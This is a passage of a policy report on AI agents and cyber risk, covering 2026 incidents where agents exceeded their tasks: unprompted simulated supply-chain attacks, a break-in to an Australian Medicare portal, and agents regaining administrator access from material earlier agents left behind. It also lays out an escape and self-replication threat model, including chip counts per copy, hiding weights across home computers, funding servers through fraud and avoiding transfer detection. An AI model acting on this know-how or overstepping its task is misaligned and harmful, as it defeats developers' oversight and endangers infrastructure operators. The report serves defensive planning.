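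In September the institute reported a test of GPT-6 Astra in which all the targets were simulated and the filters against hacking were again off. It measured how often an agent carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the victims rely on, against targets outside its task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

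That is a large increase between two models from the same developer. But the simulation may have been easier than a real network with its own defenders, and Astra can often detect when it is being tested, so it might behave differently elsewhere. The result is evidence that newer agents are more able and more inclined to overstep. The test didn't address whether they could then keep running without their operator.

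### Surviving through what earlier agents leave behind

An agent's work can continue after the agent stops running. On July 9, the agent that had started OpenAI's main message board heard from a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new one went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try risky experiments, which could ruin those agents' own tasks but would produce information for the rest.

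The clearest example came on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, when agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuild a whole group of servers. In the British tests, an agent also left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents picked them up.

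This can happen without stolen weights or money, as long as someone keeps starting similar agents, which AI developers do all day. A developer can still end such an incident, but it has to stop every related model and clean up everything those models left behind, including on other companies' servers. OpenAI needed nine days after it recognised the problem to find the last version of the model. A foreign utility that hears on the first day that the agents are off should still ask what they left behind that later agents might find.

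### Tests of the skills needed for self-replication

In METR's 2024 threat model, AI agents would survive more independently. They would get hold of their own weights, earn money through fraud, rent or buy chips, and spread across hidden groups of computers until shutting them all down became impractical. METR found no decisive barrier to this if the agents became skilled enough, which they clearly weren't at the time.

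The UK institute has since tested many of the necessary skills separately. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. With ten attempts at each task, the best of five models had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 families. Models could rent a server and write a program that copies itself, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

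The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave the best models a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. The institute still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. The tests use simplified environments, and a real agent has to complete all the steps in a row. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

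Those figures are a year old, but the incidents of 2026 add some evidence from real systems. Agents can now break into a well-staffed technology company, and many of the July agents worked for several days. They have had mixed success at obtaining accounts. Agents tried to register at Hugging Face, but METR reports that OpenAI has seen no successful registration. They used other people's exposed credentials instead. Mythos 5 created false identities on a site for sharing code, but a bank or a seller of expensive computing power can ask for more than an email address.

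The largest remaining gap is between showing these skills separately and combining them. No agent in the incidents above completed the whole sequence of obtaining weights, paying for chips with money it had acquired, and continuing to run after its operator tried to stop it.

### The chips needed for one copy

Whether an AI agent can survive and spread outside its developer's computers depends largely on the size of its model. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, needs 1,050 gigabytes of memory for those weights if each parameter takes up one byte. Holding the weights alone would require 14 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, rounded up). Chips usually come in servers of eight, so a copy would probably occupy two servers, with some memory left over for the text it is working on.

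Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory, usually at some cost in quality.

| Hardware | Memory | Needed at one byte per parameter | Needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data-centre chip | 141 GB | 8 | 4 |
| Older data-centre chip | 80 GB | 14 | 7 |
| Expensive home graphics card | 24 GB | 44 | 22 |
| Ordinary home graphics card | 8 GB | 132 | 66 |

**Home computers** are poorly suited to running such a model. An agent would have to split it across 44 machines with expensive graphics cards, and all of them would have to work in turn to produce each word or part of a word. If each step over the internet took a twentieth of a second, the model would need 2.2 seconds per word, or about 37 minutes for a thousand words. The model would also stop working if a single machine was missing. If each were switched on 95% of the time, all 44 would be on only about 10%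 of the time. Spare machines would reduce these interruptions but wouldn't make the model faster.

Home computers are much better suited to hiding an inactive model than to running one. If the weights were split across a thousand computers, they would take up about one gigabyte on each, less than many films. Gruetzemacher's hypothetical system that stores itself on consumer devices and stays inactive is therefore more plausible than one that runs on them. It would have to get back into a data centre to do anything quickly.

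**Rented servers** are fast enough but cost money. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, running one copy on 16 chips costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. Organised criminals could afford that. Americans reported about $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud to the FBI in 2023, and agents that took 1.2% of that could pay for 100 copies for a year. Because the chips can work on several conversations at once, each copy can serve many agents, so 100 copies might run thousands.

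Renting servers still leaves traces, because someone has to open an account, pay the bill and move 1,050 gigabytes onto them. The transfer takes over two hours at a gigabit per second and almost five days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A developer that watches for large transfers out of its network has a fair chance of noticing the theft of a frontier model, but downloading an open-weight model would raise no suspicion because thousands of people do it for ordinary reasons.

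Agents also need less hardware as smaller models improve. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model the company used for its investigation, runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines. A website comment is weak evidence, but a government could cheaply test the claim. The result would matter because an agent doesn't need the best model to commit fraud and keep a few servers running.

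### The forecast of an internet-wide botnet

In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent ..." in 6–12 months, or between March and September 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

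Many security researchers doubt that AI agents can survive and spread outside their developer's computers. Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet consists of millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems. No single flaw gives access to all of them, and the network can keep working after losing any part.

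This is a strong objection to the word "entire", but the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". The objection is also weaker against an attacker that can look for a new flaw at each target, as the agents did inside Hugging Face. That search takes computing time at every target, whereas a traditional worm needs almost none to spread. Some parts of the internet are also less diverse than its routers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, interviewed in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), argued that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

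The other main objection is that chips are scarce. John Thickstun of Cornell University thinks agents would need human help to get much more computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and chips. A commercial provider can cut off the swarm's access to its model, and someone has to pay for the computing if the swarm uses an open-weight model instead. Lee says this gives defenders a form of control they have never had over botnets.

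But the model can run on a few rented servers while the hijacked computers run a small program that takes orders, as Hugging Face's servers did in July. The Conficker worm built a botnet of this size without any AI, infecting millions of computers from 2008 onwards. Scarce chips therefore limit how many decisions a swarm can make more than how many machines it can include. Lee's leash still applies, because defenders who find the few servers are left with an ordinary botnet. But they would have to find all of them, and the agents could use the hijacked machines to disguise where the orders come from.

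Critics also note that July's agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters off, in an environment that failed to isolate them. Better isolation and filters would have prevented much of what happened, so extrapolating from July to agents in ordinary use is risky. But a person who runs an open-weight model can also leave the filters off, and Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to such models after its safeguards blocked them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If so, these models should reach the level of July's agents between October 2026 and July 2027, which overlaps with Amodei's period.

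A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 still looks unlikely. A botnet that AI agents run for months, causing billions of dollars in damage, looks considerably more likely and would be enough to test country C's emergency plan. But governments should be careful not to mistake ordinary failures for an AI attack. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US air traffic in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

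### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would test the whole sequence at once. Testers would give an agent a strong open-weight model, a small sum of money and a server that it would lose after a week. The agent would have to find new computers, pass identity checks at participating companies, earn or obtain money within the test, and move its weights. A second team would then spend a month trying to delete every copy. If the newest models repeatedly fail, for example because they can't pay for chips, a government can concentrate on cloud companies and banks. If they succeed even one time in ten, the government should plan for copies that nobody controls, because attackers can try more than ten times.

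A real incident could answer the question sooner. After the developer or cloud company has stopped every session it knows of, investigators should check whether the activity continues, where the model is running and who is paying. One confirmed case of an agent running for weeks on money and chips it had obtained itself, without a person quietly restarting it, would show that survival is possible. For Amodei's forecast to prove right, investigators would also have to find, by September 2027, a botnet that runs without human control, spans many unrelated kinds of system and comes back after coordinated attempts to remove it.

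## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used another AI model to investigate the break-in. Attackers and defenders can buy or download much the same tools. If these tools help attackers more, country C's water utility becomes less safe each time models improve, and hardening can only slow the decline. If they help defenders more, the utility mainly has to hold out until its suppliers have used the tools.

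A defender who keeps fixing flaws in a piece of software may eventually remove them all, because the number of flaws is finite. That would end the attacker's traditional advantage in computer security, which is needing only one flaw while the defender has to fix every one. The defender also owns the code and can change it, while the attacker often sees only the finished product.

### A model of the search for flaws

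Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides search harder. They count "zero days", which in their model are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender misses a fraction (N − D)/N of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold

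zero days = A × (N − D)/N

where neither A nor D can be larger than N. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker holds 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker holds 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Better tools for everyone therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. This is true even if the attacker always searches twice as hard. The attacker then holds 50 zero days when the defender has found 50 flaws, but only 10 when the defender has found 90.

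Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. They show that relaxing the first or the third assumption doesn't change the basic pattern. Relaxing the first helps the defender. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and in the extreme case an attacker who searches no harder than the defender has no flaws left to exploit.

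The second assumption is less certain because programmers add flaws whenever they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to win decisively only if AI tools find most of the flaws in a system faster than programmers add new ones.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it, so for the water utility, D should count only the flaws fixed on its own computers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar objection about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. If they invest nothing, D is zero and the attacker can use every flaw it finds. The attacker may not even need a flaw, since July's agents got into Hugging Face with exposed credentials.

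*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask if the balance favours attack or defence. The balance can refer to how difficult an attack is, how much damage it does or how tempting it is to attack first, and in each case the aim is to shift it towards defence. This is reasonable general advice, but a government with a limited budget still needs to know which of its systems are becoming harder to defend.

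### Measurements of attack

The most detailed public tests of AI attackers come from Britain's AISI. In its simulated company network, The Last Ones, an agent must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that these steps would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | AISI |
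| GPT-5.5 | 2 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | OpenAI |

AISI published its results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, and the other results come from OpenAI. Ten attempts are too few to separate models with such similar success rates, because a model that succeeds 7 times out of 10 could have a true success rate between about 35% and 93%.

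The simulation is easier than a real attack. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that there are no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the agent at each step, it would avoid removal for all 32 steps only 19% of the time (0.95³²), and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. An attacker who tried 100 such networks would still take over about 12.

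AISI also tracks the length of tasks that an agent can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks. At the February rate, the length would reach a little over two hours by December 2026.

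Mythos Preview was already far beyond that in the spring. It completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the tasks, and on the sixth after AISI removed the limit. AISI therefore can't tell whether the trend has become steeper or these two models were a one-off jump, and it is building harder tests with active defences.

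### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On the defenders' side, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws automatically. For the final, which covered 54 million lines of code, the organisers hid 63 flaws in real software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the hidden flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. On average, a task cost about $152 and a patch took 45 minutes.

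The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. The software's own maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time, which is slight evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in real software during a paid follow-up, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In April 2026, Anthropic began a larger effort, Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early use of Mythos Preview to search their own software. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives no total for the flaws the partners fixed, but Mozilla fixed all 271 that it found in one version of Firefox. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

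Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and often only a few volunteers maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results at each stage:

| Stage, on November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
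| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 12% of the reported flaws. They had probably patched a higher share of the real ones, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of those may be mistaken. But the backlog is growing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that in May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Since then, Anthropic has reported about 650 more flaws a month, and maintainers have patched about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting today. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

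Outsiders have doubts about these figures. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger counted only 202. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. This gap matters because a maintainer who expects an emergency and finds a minor bug will respond more slowly to the next report. VulnCheck sells competing information about flaws, but the security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

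OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, puts more effort into patches. In its open-source work, human experts check each finding and develop a patch before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458, equal to 24% of the issues. That is twice Anthropic's share, although the two companies count different things. Daybreak also includes a commercial tool, Codex Security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that more than 500,000 of the tool's findings had been fixed by June, but software counted these automatically, and people had marked only about 70,000 as fixed.

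Companies fix their own code faster than volunteers do. Customers of a similar Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were this fast because they didn't have to go through anyone else. Flaws are now easy to find, but the people who decide what goes into the code are in short supply.

None of these programmes counts how many machines have the patches installed. Anthropic warns that its "patched" figure doesn't mean users have the fix.

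### How long machines stay open

A published patch helps attackers find the flaw, so users need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. If half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the patch every 30 days, the share still unpatched after t days is 0.5^(t/30). The 30-day figure is an assumption, so the table also gives results for much faster and slower patching.

| Time after the patch | Half patched every 10 days | Every 30 days | Every 60 days |
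|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 98% open | 99% open | Nearly 100% open |
| 2 days | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 14 days | 38% | 72% | 85% |
| 30 days | 13% | 50% | 71% |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 13% | 35% |

At the middle patching rate, defenders will have patched half the machines if an attacker takes a month to build a working attack. If the attack takes only six hours to build, almost all the machines will still be vulnerable, and even patching three times as fast would make hardly any difference. To have 90% of machines patched after two days, defenders would have to patch half of the remaining ones every 14 hours, which would require automatic updates for most software.

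AI agents are moving towards faster attacks. OpenAI reported in June that its model GPT-5.5-Cyber turned 39.5% of the known flaws in the ExploitGym test into working attacks. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), an executive at the security company SpecterOps says the next version took less than a day to finish research that earlier models hadn't completed in weeks. OpenAI chose that testimonial, and real attacks also require access to the target, but defenders still shouldn't rely on having a month.

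AI also shortens the time needed to write a patch, but machines stay vulnerable until the patch is installed. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If half the remaining machines then receive the patch every 30 days, the average machine stays vulnerable for another 43 days, or 57 in total. Cutting the two weeks to DARPA's 45 minutes would reduce the total by only about a quarter.

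The software industry's usual rules for publishing details of security flaws are based on the assumption that attackers are slow. A researcher who finds a flaw typically publishes the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch is released if that comes sooner. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched every 30 days, 35% are still vulnerable 45 days after the patch is released.

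### Early access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that defenders can get ahead if they receive the best models first. The idea is sound in principle because, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, each flaw that only the defender finds leaves the attacker one fewer to exploit. Whether it works depends on who gets access and how long the head start lasts.

Anthropic has expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OpenAI offers two tiers of access to people and organisations it has approved. Daybreak Blue removes some filters from OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking. In OpenAI's own test, the Red model completed 95% of advanced hacking requests, while the general model on the Blue tier completed 2%. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders because it handles ordinary work such as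 reviewing code and checking patches.

OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, operators of essential services, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The subsidy lowers the price, but a small water utility also needs someone who can use the tools and is allowed to change its equipment.

In June, OpenAI listed access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, in addition to its work with the American and British governments. The list has no government from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Countries left off the list still benefit indirectly when someone fixes widely used software. For example, Anthropic's published findings include a flaw in DHIS2, a health-data system that many low- and middle-income countries run. But nobody with early access is likely to look for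 flaws in the billing software that a local company wrote for country C's utility.

The head start also requires keeping attackers away from the best models. GPT-5.5 was publicly available when AISI tested its safeguards and, after six hours of work, found a single method that got past them on every malicious request it tried. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

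Open-weight models end defenders' head start. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it trailed by just under seven months. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 for the closed models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI then asked again.

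Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between August and November 2026, a period that has already passed. AISI warns that its measurements can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers can match such a large jump. It planned to test a newer model, Kimi K3. Defenders should probably assume that the head start from April is over or nearly over.

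Four to seven months would be enough time for most machines to receive a patch released on the first day. If half the remaining machines receive it every 30 days, about 6% are still vulnerable after 120 days and less than 1% after 210. But in early November, almost seven months after Glasswing began, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no patch. An attacker with a similar AI model may well find the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, similar tools help the defender because a flaw that both sides know about does no harm. But if the defender hasn't fixed the flaw, similar tools help the attacker.

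### Three kinds of system

**Large software firms** are most likely to gain from AI. A company that makes a browser can search its own code with the best models, fix what it finds and update most users automatically. Google fixed a serious flaw that OpenAI's model had found in Chrome, and Mozilla's work on Firefox suggests that a firm can handle hundreds of such flaws at once.

Mozilla's tenfold increase also shows how many flaws earlier models missed, so it isn't yet clear that the flaws are running out. Repeating the search with stronger models would provide the best evidence. If each new model finds fewer serious flaws in the same browser, even with more computing power, defenders are approaching the far side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. If the number keeps rising, or programmers add flaws as fast as AI removes them, attackers still have the advantage. Firms could publish these counts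 without revealing details of unfixed flaws.

**Small organisations** will probably lose ground to attackers, at least for the next few years. A rural clinic doesn't write its own software and may have nobody who installs updates promptly, so many security improvements never reach its computers. It may do better if it moves its records to a large cloud company that updates the software itself, or buys protection from one of the security firms that use OpenAI's models on behalf of their customers. The clinic would then benefit from the larger company's defences, but would also be exposed if they failed.

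For these organisations, the most useful measure is the one assumed above, the number of days it takes to patch half the remaining machines. Governments could measure this by size and type of organisation, since many outdated systems are visible from the internet. They would also need to know how many break-ins used a flaw that already had a patch, and how old the patch was. If the typical age of those patches falls from months to days while small organisations patch no faster, AI is helping the attackers.

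**Operational technology** is the hardest case to judge. Patches reach pump controllers slowly, if at all. If half the remaining unpatched controllers received a fix each year, two-thirds would still be vulnerable after seven months. AI is finding flaws in this area too. Anthropic's list includes one in open62541, software that industrial equipment uses to exchange data.

On the other hand, there is little evidence that AI agents can reliably attack industrial equipment. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack there in 3 of 10 attempts. When GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos Preview failed, they got stuck on the office computers they had to get through before reaching the control system. This suggests that the barrier between the office and the pumps gives the utility much of its protection,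 and that the utility should segment its network before trying to patch every controller.

A better test would use real controllers from several manufacturers, a properly segmented network and a team of defenders on duty. Testers would run it with the usual defences, then again with AI helping the defenders, and record how often the attacking agent changed something physical. If AI-assisted defenders stopped nearly every attack, the utility could reasonably delay replacing its old equipment. If the agent still succeeded in one attempt out of ten, the utility should pay first for manual controls and mechanical limits.

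## Would governments notice in time, and would they be told?

Better tools help only if defenders know they are under attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI told the government 84 days later. In November, the US homeland security secretary made the opposite mistake when he suggested that superintelligence had caused ordinary outages.

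### What a government has to find out

If the pumps fail at country C's water utility, the government has to find out whether someone or something is interfering with them, whether an AI is responsible, and whether that AI is acting on anyone's instructions. The utility has only part of the evidence needed to answer these questions.

| What C needs to know | Most useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
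| Is something wrong? | Pump readings, alarms, records of logins and changed settings | The utility |
| Is an AI behind it? | Traffic to a company that runs AI models, unusual use of chips, records of what a model wrote | Cloud company, model provider or developer |
| Is the AI acting on instructions? | The task it received, its written reasoning, the account and payment behind it | Developer or cloud company |

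The utility may be able to tell that an intruder is automated, for example if it tries hundreds of commands a minute without a break. But ordinary malware is automated too, and a human criminal may be using AI for part of the work. A developer's record of its model writing those commands would be close to proof. If an open-weight model is running on a rented server, the only such record may be on that server, so the cloud company should save a copy of the server before closing the account.

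Even complete records may not settle whether an AI was following instructions. OpenAI had told the agent in Australia to research medical spending, but nobody had told it to break into anything. A state that ordered an attack could claim that its agent had also exceeded its instructions, and the state would control the records that could disprove this.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance, and the agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an OpenAI agent's breach of that website from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was in an internal evaluation and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, failed, and turned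 to the Medicare website on June 18 (early on June 19 in Canberra).

The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, deleted anything or left itself a way back in. The damage was slight, but the warning took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

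| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the break-in | June 18 to August 11 | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but doesn't tell Australia | August 11 to September 10 | 30 |
| The warning travels from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

More than half of the delay passed before anyone knew about the break-in. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of agent runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the review. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have looked, and Australia might still not know about the break-in.

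OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The company said it spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). During that month, the flaw remained open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the company sent its warning, though Altman may not have known about the breach.

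The warning was an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42am on September 10, and staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the mailbox. After a weekend, Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard four days later. Australia's home affairs minister has said that AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack to about ten hours. If he is right, attackers could exploit a flaw before staff read the email reporting it.

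At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, by his account, the company hadn't gone straight to ministers because staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims without waiting until it fully understood an incident. He also said the company now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and that this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another hack the previous week within 48 hours. This is only one case, described by the company itself, but it suggests that a developer can remove most of the delay by watching its agents while they run.

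On November 10, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced that AI companies would have to report AI incidents. The government kept the review's findings private. The relevant recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so Australia has no deadline yet. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose large penalties. The police haven't opened an investigation because nobody formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

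A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have received the email after 57 days instead of 84. To avoid the 54 days before discovery, either OpenAI would have had to notice what its agent was doing or the agency would have had to notice what was happening on its own server. Albanese said that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

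### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 16, separate failures hit Microsoft, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines. The most serious was on November 13, when the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for nearly five hours and airlines cancelled more than 18,000. Three days later, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert blamed "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mullin said the expert's theory, that AI programs that rewrite their own code had overwhelmed older systems, "kind of makes sense" to him. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he gave no technical evidence.

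Investigators of the air traffic failure focused on a router that the contractor L3Harris had installed at a radio communications facility in Arkansas. The installation led to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and this overload disrupted aircraft communications and radar feeds at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route traffic centres. In mid-November, investigators still didn't know exactly why the installation had caused the overload.

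The AI theory was more tempting because, coincidentally, the FAA had greatly expanded its use of an AI tool for planning air routes three days before the flights stopped. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) said this made Mullin's explanation "especially convincing". Meanwhile, *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that shoppers were panic-buying and rumours of a nationwide blackout were spreading online. Mullin was trying to calm the alarm but may have added to it.

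He also said he was 98% certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks, because nobody had claimed responsibility and officials saw no suspicious traffic. He was probably right, but these are poor reasons to rule out an AI agent. An agent acting without orders has no reason to claim an attack, and Australian officials saw no suspicious traffic either. The router was much better evidence because it explained what had gone wrong.

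Some false alarms are unavoidable because ordinary faults are common. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious outages a year and an AI agent causes one of them. Investigators have a test that recognises 90% of the outages that AI agents cause, but wrongly blames AI for 2% of the others. They will get about 20 false alarms a year, and an outage the test flags has only about a 4% chance of being the one an AI agent caused. If AI agents caused 50 of the 1,000 outages, that chance would be about 70%. For now, a suspicion of AI justifies saving logs and calling developers, but not shutting down a network or making a public announcement.

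### RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how officials might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services elsewhere. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

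The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. They wanted China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and they needed its help at once to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. A president who has already mobilised against China will have trouble asking for that help a week later.

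They did find some measures that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Many noted that the people who could do this mostly work for AI companies, and that the government would need information from whoever owned the affected networks.

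RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a second game, Societal Warfare, covers seven two-hour runs between June 2025 and April 2026. In this game, people caused the crisis from the start. In the scenario, China spread propaganda that exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart in time to respond. They also found that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

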